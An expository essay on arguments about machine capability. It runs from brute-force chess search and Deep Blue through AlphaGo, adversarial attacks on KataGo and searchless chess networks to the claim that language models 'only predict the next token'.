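Most programmers agreed with him for about two decades. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search made type A programs stronger. A type B program that was poor at selecting which moves to ignore would sometimes discard the one that mattered. *Cray Blitz*, which won the world computer championship in 1983, began as a type B program. *Computer Chess and Search* explains that the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and that a faster computer allowed its programmers to stop discarding them.

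### Alpha-beta pruning

Type A programs also benefited from alpha-beta pruning, which skips most of the tree without changing the result of the search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Newell and Simon invented the method, and John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

In the example above, suppose the program has already found that White's first move is worth +1. The first Black reply it tries to White's second move leads to −7. The program can now reject the second move without checking the other two replies, because the move is worth at most −7 to White. If the first reply it tries to White's third move also rules that move out, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

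The saving grows enormously with depth. Take 35 legal moves per position, a common modern estimate, and a search of eight half-moves. The number of lines is

$$35^8 \approx 2.25 \times 10^{12}$$

At 200 million positions a second, the usual figure for Deep Blue, evaluating the end of every line would take 3.1 hours. With ideal pruning, the number falls to

$$35^4 + 35^4 - 1 \approx 3 \times 10^6$$

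which takes 0.015 seconds. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move at each of White's four turns, but must check all 35 replies at each of Black's. This gives the first 35<sup>4</sup>. To prove that White can get no more than that score, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns and must check all of White's moves, which gives the second. One line belongs to both proofs, hence the minus one.

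| Depth in half-moves | Every line | Ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
| 8 | 3.1 hours | 0.015 seconds |
| 10 | 160 days | 0.5 seconds |
| 12 | 535 years | 18 seconds |

These times count only the positions at the ends of lines. Real programs also do worse than the ideal, which requires trying the best move first every time. A program that could always do that would not need to search. But a good guess at the order, which can come from a shallower search, gives much of the benefit. A bad guess slows the search but, unlike a type B program's mistake, never changes the result.

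Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time, but the number of positions to search still grows exponentially with depth. The people who predicted this growth were right, but their forecast also depended on search becoming impractical before programs were good enough to beat a champion, which does not follow from the mathematics.

### How much playing strength depth buys

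Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested how much stronger a program gets as it searches deeper. He made Belle, a chess machine he had built with special-purpose hardware, play against copies of itself that differed only in how many half-moves ahead they looked. Heinz (2000) describes the experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. In 1982, Thompson had versions with depths of three to eight half-moves play 100 games, 20 between each pair of neighbouring depths. Each extra half-move added 246 rating points on average. In 1983, he and Joe Condon had versions with depths of four to nine half-moves all play each other, in 300 games, and the average gain was 217 points.

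A gain of 246 rating points corresponds to an expected score of roughly 80%, or 16 points out of 20. So the version that searched deeper was winning easily, although it had no more chess knowledge than its opponent.

Heinz argues that these experiments are much too small to measure the gain. By his formula, a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true scoring rate of about 62% to 97%, or a rating difference of about 90 to 640 points. Such a match is good evidence that the deeper version is stronger, but it cannot show whether the benefit shrinks with depth. Heinz estimated that detecting that would take at least 1,000 games per match. He ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 half-moves, and found that the benefit does shrink. As depth increased, the version searching one half-move further won a smaller share of its games and drew more, while its share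 of losses stayed about the same.

Some programmers expected physics to stop the improvement much sooner. In December 1981, a programmer posting as "jim" wrote in a newsgroup that the theoretical limit for his brute-force program, TECH, was about 13 half-moves. He compared this with Thompson's estimate of 11. Reaching 13 would take about 400,000 parallel processors, and he recalled that the speed of light would be a limit on adding more. By 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had run the program Crafty to 14 half-moves on a set of test positions, and Heinz later took his own program to 16. These searches were not done in games at tournament speed, and their depths are not quite comparable with the 1981 figure, because modern programs cut some lines short and extend others. The 1981 estimate may have been right for TECH, but it did not hold for programs that searched differently.

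### Deep Blue

Thompson's results raised the obvious question of what a much faster machine could do. The engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. With ideal pruning and 35 moves per position, such a machine could search almost four half-moves deeper. At 217 rating points per half-move, it would gain more than 800 points. Belle had reached master level, which is about 2200, and Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851. The calculation is crude, since real pruning is not ideal, the gains shrink with depth, and a program's advantage over a copy of itself may not carry over to other opponents. But it uses measurements of what search had achieved, and it suggested that a faster machine could reach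 world-champion level.

By 1997, Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors. *Deep Blue* (2002), by its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, gives its average speed during the match as 126 million positions a second, below the 200 million that most accounts give. The machine searched widely to a basic depth and then searched deeper along forcing lines, such as those where one side had only one good move. Its evaluation function, built into the chips, recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team worked with grandmasters to tune the program. It also used a collection of prepared opening moves and a database of grandmaster games.

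Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, winning the first game, losing the second, drawing the next three and losing the sixth in 19 moves. According to Hoekenga, Kasparov offered a pawn in the second game, expecting the machine to take it as programs usually did. Deep Blue continued its own attack instead. Kasparov thought this looked like human planning, and he resigned a position he could have drawn. He later suggested that a person might have helped the machine. There was no real evidence for this, but his suspicion shows how different the play was from what he expected of a program. The programmer who posted in 1981 had predicted that a search of 13 half-moves would find tactical ideas deep enough to look like strategy.

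The six games show that a machine of this kind could play at a champion's level, which was the point in dispute. They are too few to prove that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, especially since he played some of them badly. Programs on ordinary computers have since become much stronger than any human player.

### Is "brute force" a fair name?

The name "brute-force search" suggests a machine that tries everything and knows nothing about chess. This is a fairer description of Deep Blue's search than of its knowledge. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) compares Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with about two for a human player. A person who can compete at a hundred-millionth of the speed must be extraordinarily good at choosing which positions to examine, and Deep Blue had nothing close to that skill.

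But Deep Blue did not search every line of play. Simon, who in 1996 still called what it did thinking, described it as a combination of brute force and selectivity, which people combine in different proportions. He admitted that he had not foreseen how large a part brute force would play. Some of what looks like selectivity is only pruning, which skips lines that provably cannot affect the choice of move and so requires no understanding of chess. The extensions and the evaluation function, however, depend on what chess players have learned about which moves and positions matter.

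One could therefore partly defend Dreyfus by saying that search did not win alone, because human judgement entered through the evaluation function. No program has shown that it could have beaten Kasparov in 1997 by counting pieces and searching, so the match does not refute someone who doubted only that. But chess programs had used evaluation functions since Shannon's paper, and the people who said that machines "only search" were talking about these programs. Their forecast was false if "only searching" includes using a large evaluation function. Otherwise, it did not apply to the programs people were building, because it described them wrongly.

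The help of human experts doesn't mean that the programmers were really playing, because that help came before the game, whereas Block's Jones needed his grandmasters during it. Shannon had already considered whether a program could play better than its designer. The designer could in principle work out the program's moves by hand, but not in the time available, so the program might well be the stronger player in an actual game.

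### Where the argument failed

Stated as a series of steps, the pessimists' argument runs as follows.

1. Chess programs choose moves by searching, without a grandmaster's sense of which moves deserve attention.
2. Nobody can play at the highest level without that sense.
3. Therefore no such program will play at the highest level.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise was roughly true of Deep Blue, so the second premise must be wrong, because the conclusion turned out to be false. The evidence for the second premise was entirely about people. De Groot and Charness had shown that human players improve by learning to recognise more, not by calculating more. A person who examines two positions a second has no other way to improve, but Belle was able to calculate more and improved by doing so.

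The research on human players was sound, but it could not support a claim about every possible player. People bridged that gap by assuming that there was no other way to play well, because they knew of none. Not knowing of another way may be a reason to doubt that one will appear soon, particularly if people have looked long and thoroughly. It does not show that another way is impossible, because people may simply not have found it. In this case, they already knew of brute-force search but had dismissed it as too weak. Strong chess networks that play without search have since provided another way.

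A calculation would have made the second premise much stronger. Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> continuations is one, and it is still an excellent reason to think that no program will play perfect chess by examining every line. The pessimists applied this argument against perfect play to good play, but Deep Blue only had to play better than Kasparov, who was himself far from perfect.

Optimists were wrong too. Korf notes in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that from about 1960 researchers almost continuously promised a champion program within ten years. Simon's 1957 forecast was thirty years too early, and he expected success to come from selective search. Others overcorrected and became too pessimistic. The computer scientist Drew McDermott admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

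Hofstadter's forecast failed for a related reason. He was right that people who play chess well can also do many other things, but Deep Blue played chess well without those other abilities. It could not discuss poetry, or even the game it had just won. This counts against inferring general intelligence from a machine's success at a hard task, as enthusiasts are more likely to do.

### Flight without flapping wings

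McDermott and Hofstadter both compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings, but drew opposite conclusions. McDermott wrote that anyone who denies that Deep Blue thinks about chess might as well deny that airplanes fly, since their wings don't flap. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game but lost its first match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a player can bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping.

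McDermott compares flying to thinking about chess and flapping to the human way of thinking about it, whereas Hofstadter compares flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking. Shannon foresaw this choice in 1950, when he wrote that a skilful chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

McDermott's main argument is that a process can look blind in its details and still be intelligent as a whole. Commentators said that Deep Blue did not understand chess because it searched through moves blindly. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a neuron has no more insight than a line of code. A grandmaster's skill, for example, might come from comparing the position with 10,000 others stored in memory. We would call this insight because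 the grandmaster is aware of the right comparison but not of the work that found it. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could read through them one at a time, and they would seem as mechanical as Deep Blue's search.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simple steps rule out thought, but it does not show that Deep Blue thought, since a pocket calculator also works by simple steps. McDermott called the machine only a "little bit" intelligent, because it knew a great deal about one narrow subject and could not even recognise a chess piece. Hofstadter's view has a different weakness. If chess stops requiring thought as soon as a machine plays it well, the same could happen to any other task, and success would never count as evidence of thinking. He did expect some activities to be different, such as music and literature, which he believed require a soul.

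In the same article, Searle, who devised the Chinese room, more bluntly compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He also pointed out that chess, unlike football or war, is solvable, because both players can see the whole board and every position has a best move. He was right about the mathematics, but Deep Blue won by estimating the value of positions rather than by solving the game, which makes the comparison with a calculator less apt.

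None of these disagreements was about how well the machine could play. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as later saying that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that it revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. That is a reasonable objection from someone who wants to understand the human mind, but it doesn't show any limit on how well Deep Blue could play.

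### From chess to other tasks

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a general conclusion from cases like this one in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over seventy years, AI researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale in this way. The lesson is bitter because researchers had put years of work into the approaches that lost. In chess, he says, many of them responded that brute-force search would not generalise and was not how people play.

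Deep Blue fits this account imperfectly. Its hand-built evaluation function is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton says researchers rely on too much, and the team believed that it contributed to the result. The essay also generalises from fields in which methods that relied on computation eventually did best, so it is no basis for predicting how long the next field will take or whether the necessary computing power will be affordable. It is useful mainly as a warning that when a method improves steadily with more computation, its present weakness is poor evidence of how well it will eventually perform.

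One objection is that chess is unusually easy for a machine. Shannon chose it partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined. A program can list every legal move, work out exactly how each one changes the board, and estimate the value of the resulting position with simple arithmetic. It can therefore examine billions of moves without playing them. McCarthy said that chess programs also rely on effectively having to consider only a few branches of the tree of possible moves. The same approach did much worse in Go, which has a larger board.

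Running a company is different in all of these respects. Nobody can list the available actions, a planner can only guess how customers and competitors will respond, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Searching 200 million positions a second would help little, because the planner cannot predict what position each action would lead to.

The objection is correct, and it limits what Deep Blue's victory can prove. The match refutes the general claim that a machine cannot reach the human level at a task without the ability people use for it, since one counterexample is enough, however unusual. But it gives no reason to expect search to succeed at every task. A critic who predicts that search will fail in business because nobody can simulate the consequences of a decision is making a much better argument than the one that failed in chess. The critic names something search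 needs and lacks, and others can check whether a new system supplies it.

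## What mechanism still decides: Go, blind spots and cost

Like chess, Go has clear rules and no hidden information, which makes it convenient for a machine. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points and capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Yet for nearly two decades after Deep Blue's victory at chess, no program could beat a top Go professional without a handicap.

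### Why search stalled at Go

The usual explanation is that Go has too many moves. A typical position offers about 250, against 35 in chess, so a search of eight half-moves covers

$$250^8 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{19}$$

lines. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, evaluating the end of every line would take about 2,400 years. But ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces the number to

$$250^4 + 250^4 - 1 \approx 7.8 \times 10^9$$

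which takes 39 seconds. Players in a serious game have minutes for each move, so a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue could have looked about eight half-moves ahead if its pruning was good. Two more half-moves would have taken 2.7 hours, so the number of moves does limit depth. It does not explain why the programs were so weak, because chess programs play reasonably well with much shallower searches. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the author recalls a chess program that he and two other students wrote in 2001. It listed all sequences of four moves, counted the pieces at the end of each one, and checkmated their professor in front of the class.

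Piece-counting works in chess because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. Go has no useful rule that is as quick to compute. All the stones are alike, and their number is a poor guide to who is winning. The result depends on which groups of stones will survive. A group is safe once it encloses two separate empty points, but whether it can do so may depend on a fight lasting dozens of moves, and a stone on the far side of the board may decide the outcome. Shannon's remedy for chess, searching until the position is quiet, helps little when several such fights are unresolved at once. A position eight half-moves ahead is then hardly easier to judge than the current one. Programmers wrote evaluation functions for Go, but these were slow and unreliable, and searching deeper with a bad one mostly produces more bad estimates.

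### Random playouts and learned evaluation

A Go program can avoid evaluating unfinished positions by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, when it is easy to score. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the share of wins as its estimate of the original position. The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried a version of this in 1993. With 1,000 random games, chance alone puts the estimate off by only about 1.6 percentage points. The random moves themselves cause a larger error. Suppose Black makes a threat and only one of White's 200 possible replies stops it. White will miss that reply in 199 of every 200 random games, so the program will rate the position as lost even if any competent player could hold it.

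Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, corrects much of this error. The program records how well each early move in its playouts does, and runs more playouts through the moves that do well for the side playing them. White's one good reply therefore gets a growing share of the playouts, and the estimate improves. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level, but professionals still beat them easily.

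The next improvement was to learn the evaluation. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) describes how AlphaGo learned first from a database of millions of human moves and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and beat AlphaGo 100–0. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

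AlphaZero dispenses with random playouts and relies on its network's estimates. At each position *s* in the tree, the search tries the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it before the search, and *C* sets how much the search explores. The two *N*s count how often the search has visited the position and how often it has tried the move. Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has an average of 0.6 after 80 tries, and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, so its total is 0.66. Another has an average of 0.5 after 3 tries and a probability of 0.2, so its total is 1.0 and the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.5, the search will return to the first move after trying the second nine more times.

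Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which then produces better training examples.

The method that won at chess therefore had a practical limit at Go. Nobody proved that a good hand-written evaluation function for Go was impossible, but decades of work did not produce one. Programs that combined search with learned evaluation passed that limit and then surpassed the best human players. In 1997, someone could have correctly predicted that Deep Blue's method would not master Go, but would have been wrong to infer that no computer would. Learned evaluation was useful in chess too. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) says AlphaZero inspired the use of neural networks in the evaluation functions of most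 current chess engines, including Stockfish.

### The cyclic attack

Programs that learn this way beat every human player in ordinary games, but they have a weakness that those games did not reveal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, with more search, as its win rate rose.

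The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which exploited a quirk of the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

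| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo.

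People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs the same way.

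KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games, still by capturing rings, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether better defences would work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo had continued to train on cyclic positions, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also ran a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo played well against every earlier attacker. A fresh adversary, trained with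 less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. The last adversary from the arms race still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536.

Their other defence tested whether KataGo's architecture explains the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a transformer, in which every point can draw on every other point directly. It reached about the level of top human players, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games with another version of the ring attack. This result counts strongly against the developer's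 explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exposes the mistake. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

Programs like KataGo may still be able to learn to handle rings. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. The newest network they tested also dates from May 2024. But the word "superhuman" needs qualifying, because KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, yet it lost to a strategy that most amateurs could defeat.

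### Fortresses and Penrose's puzzle

Chess programs also have blind spots. One is the fortress, a position in which the weaker side cannot win but has an arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. A program that evaluates positions by counting pieces will score the stronger side as winning, and searching further may not correct the error, because every line it examines ends with the same material advantage.

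In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose publicised an extreme example, a chess position in which White has a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never give check if White keeps the king on light squares and doesn't capture either rook. Either player can then claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person who sees that nothing can change does not need to look fifty moves ahead. Chess programs at the time rated the position as an overwhelming win for Black.

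A wrong evaluation does not always lead to a wrong move. A program playing White might still move its king back and forth because it rates every other move lower. The misjudgement matters more when a program is deciding whether to enter a fortress, since it may give up a win for a position it wrongly rates even higher.

Zahavy and colleagues studied such puzzles with AlphaZero. They suggest that the puzzles are difficult partly because the positions differ from those that arise in self-play. AlphaZero cannot find perfect play in a game as large as chess, so it learns one good way of playing, which may generalise badly. They therefore trained a single network to play as a team of different players and rewarded the players for placing their pieces differently. The team did better than ordinary AlphaZero on five sets of hard puzzles, including positions based on Penrose's. It was also 50 rating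 points stronger in normal games when the program chose between the players' suggestions.

According to the same researchers, positions that confuse the best engines had become rarer by 2023 but had not disappeared, and people could still solve most of them. Penrose's puzzle is therefore weak evidence for a limit on chess programs in general. It shows what goes wrong when a program relies on a material count and cannot search far enough to correct it, and a change in training reduced that problem.

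### Chess without search

Deep Blue used search to make up for its lack of a grandmaster's judgement. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to judge each move directly, to test how well a program could play chess without searching.

The researchers took 10 million games from the online server Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained networks to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without calculating the opponent's possible replies.

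The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives the median grandmaster's rating there as 2730. The network could not have reached this level by memorising games, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model, which has an ordinary language-model architecture, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess.

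Ruoss and colleagues' network was weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 92%. The researchers suggest several reasons why the network did so much better against people. One is that people resign lost games, whereas programs play on and may be saved by an opponent's late mistake.

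Such mistakes follow from how the network works. Its only input is the current position, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. It also doesn't store a plan from one move to the next. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both may get the top score, and the program may switch between winning plans without finishing either. The researchers added a rule for repetitions and used Stockfish to choose between moves when the game was clearly won, so the rating of 2895 includes this help.

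The network may also look ahead to some extent. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer could carry out some steps of a search from one layer to the next. Their results are consistent with this: with the number of weights held constant, networks with two layers solved 55% of a set of puzzles and networks with sixteen layers solved 81%, although adding more layers did not help further. Deeper networks may be better for other reasons, so the result does not show that they search. But it is a reason not to assume that a network without a search program does nothing like search.

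### ChatGPT against the Atari

In June 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 Atari 2600 game, on its beginner setting, and ChatGPT lost badly. In Hong's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, explains the loss by saying that chess is "a search problem" and that the Atari program searches, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

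That isn't the whole explanation, because another next-token predictor plays chess competently. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, had a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison. It received each game as a list of moves in standard notation. Their own network played far better still without an explicit search. The Atari program looks only one or two moves ahead, so beating it does not require deep calculation.

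Poor board tracking explains the details of the match better. According to a summary of a news report that Hong quotes, ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the board. A player who does not know where the pieces are will lose however well it can search. Language models show the same weakness on a benchmark described in *ChessQA* (2025), where they have trouble turning a long list of moves into the correct position. To separate the explanations, one could replay the match with the same model and give it an accurate description of the board before every move. If the model still lost, poor tracking could not be the main cause.

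Tracking may not be the whole explanation either. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about chess and gave it a complete written description of each position, but it still lost every game. A player has to know where the pieces are and also judge what they can do.

Hay did not claim that the limit was permanent. He expected ChatGPT to win if it could write code and keep notes on the game, and language models have since improved greatly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one rated model, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, was stronger than the average Chess.com player, who is rated about 611. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues reported ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both on high reasoning settings. These ratings use the Lichess scale and are based on 32 games each, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Results from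 Game Arena, where language models play each other, would not help measure it, because Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, set the weakest model's rating to zero instead of using a human scale.

The two models are now much stronger than most people who play chess online, but they remain well below the median international master, who is rated 2560 on Lichess. Specialised training can close most of the remaining gap. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model of 3 billion weights to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. They trained the combined model on written analyses of the positions that followed its best candidate moves, so it learned to produce in one attempt what had previously taken several. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The combined model explains its moves in words and plays at about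 grandmaster level, but much of its chess knowledge comes from the attached network, so it is weak evidence about what a language model could do alone.

### What extra computation buys

These programs differ most clearly in how they improve. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's evaluation network was rated 1992 when it chose moves without search and 2470 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. For Leela Chess Zero, the ratings were 2418 and 2858. Both gained more than 400 points from extra computation during the game, without further training.

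Ruoss and colleagues' transformer has no such option. It evaluates each legal move once, and running it again on the same position gives the same answer. Making it stronger requires training a better network. Increasing its size from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, and doubling that added only 40. Training it also took a lot of computation because Stockfish had to search all those positions beforehand, and that earlier search is part of why the network can play without searching.

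Extra computation fixes some weaknesses better than others. KataGo still lost 72% of its games against the ring attack when it searched 10 million positions per move instead of 4,096, about 2,400 times as many. A few training games that began from ring positions helped far more against that particular adversary. When a program's evaluation is wrong about a whole class of positions, searching more of them is an inefficient way to discover the error.

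Mechanism therefore determines how a system's capability grows with time, data and computing power, and where it is likely to fail, even when it does not determine how capable the system can become. Someone who knows that a chess network does not search can safely predict that extra time will not improve its moves, but that fact would have been a bad reason to predict that it could not beat a grandmaster.

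## From "it only predicts the next word" to "it cannot think"

The most familiar argument against language models has the same form as the argument against chess programs.

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next token can think.
3. Therefore a language model cannot think.

People who argue this way usually state the first and third lines but leave out the second, which the argument depends on. The first line alone is compatible with almost any view of what these systems can do. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token" in a section on how to use such models to solve particular tasks.

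"Think" is also as vague as "understand". If we set consciousness aside, it has to refer to abilities that behaviour can reveal, such as planning ahead, tracking a changing situation, or working out an answer that nobody has supplied.

### Three things the phrase can mean

"It predicts the next token" can describe the form of the output, which comes one token at a time. This rules out very little, because every text is a sequence of tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

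$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

A program that knew the exact probability of each next token in a mathematician's proofs would therefore write proofs as good as the mathematician's. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls the two ways of generating a document statistically equivalent. It also proves that if a suitable test can tell a model's longer continuations from real text, the model's next-token error can still be reduced. An actual network might still fail to learn the right probabilities, but that limit would not come from producing one token at a time.

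The phrase "it only predicts the next word" can also describe the training objective. This is accurate for pre-training, but developers then train the model further with rewards. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that this later training changes what the model is for. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started adapting it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but they say it is still a water displacer because there is little evidence that the manufacturer adapted the basic product for lubrication.

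The AI researcher Murray Shanahan thought that later training made less difference. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an obscenity. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutrality, it might complete the sentence with "well-known politician". Shanahan regards the result as the same kind of model with slightly skewed probabilities. His view is reasonable for training on human preferences, but it fits less well when the reward depends only on a correct result.

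Neither side of this dispute can settle what a model is capable of. WD-40 loosens rusty bolts whatever its makers designed it for.

Third, the phrase can describe the process inside the network. Suppose a program chooses each word using only a count of which words have most often followed the previous one. After "the keys to the cabinet", it cannot reliably choose between "is" and "are", because the verb must agree with "keys" and the program uses only "cabinet". The second premise is true of this program for many abilities. A transformer, however, uses all the earlier tokens in its window, and the phrase doesn't specify what the transformer does with them.

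*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) separates claims about the task a model performs from claims about the algorithm it uses. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data, and nicknamed such models "stochastic parrots". Yetman points out that this description could simply mean that the model combines tokens according to their statistics, which is trivially true. It could also mean that the model draws its output from a stored table, which is a claim about the algorithm and needs evidence.

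*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it began to get the new ones right too. The researchers examined it and found that it now represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them there. "It predicts the answer" was accurate at both stages, so nobody could have learned from that description whether the network was recalling answers or calculating them.

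The argument that ChatGPT cannot think because it "only predicts the next word" often uses that phrase in two senses. Someone points out, correctly, that ChatGPT produces one token at a time. The listener pictures the word-counting program and agrees that nothing like that could plan. If the phrase means the same thing in every premise, at least one premise is doubtful.

| What "only predicts the next token" refers to | Is the first premise true? | Is the second premise plausible? |
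|---|---|---|
| The form of the output | Yes | No, because every text is a sequence of tokens |
| The training objective | Of pre-training only | Only with a further argument |
| A process that looks up which words usually come next | Not as a full account of what models do | Yes, for many abilities |

### The redescription fallacy

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this general mistake the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that a system cannot have some capacity merely because its operations can be described in simpler, less flattering terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can produce harmony. Likewise, describing brain activity as a collection of neural firings doesn't show that brains cannot think.

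Describing a language model as a word predictor is also an arbitrary choice. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who wants to be hard-nosed should stop at tokens, when one could equally say that the model only crunches numbers. But if a system could not reason because it only multiplies and adds numbers, then by the same reasoning it could not predict words, which language models plainly do.

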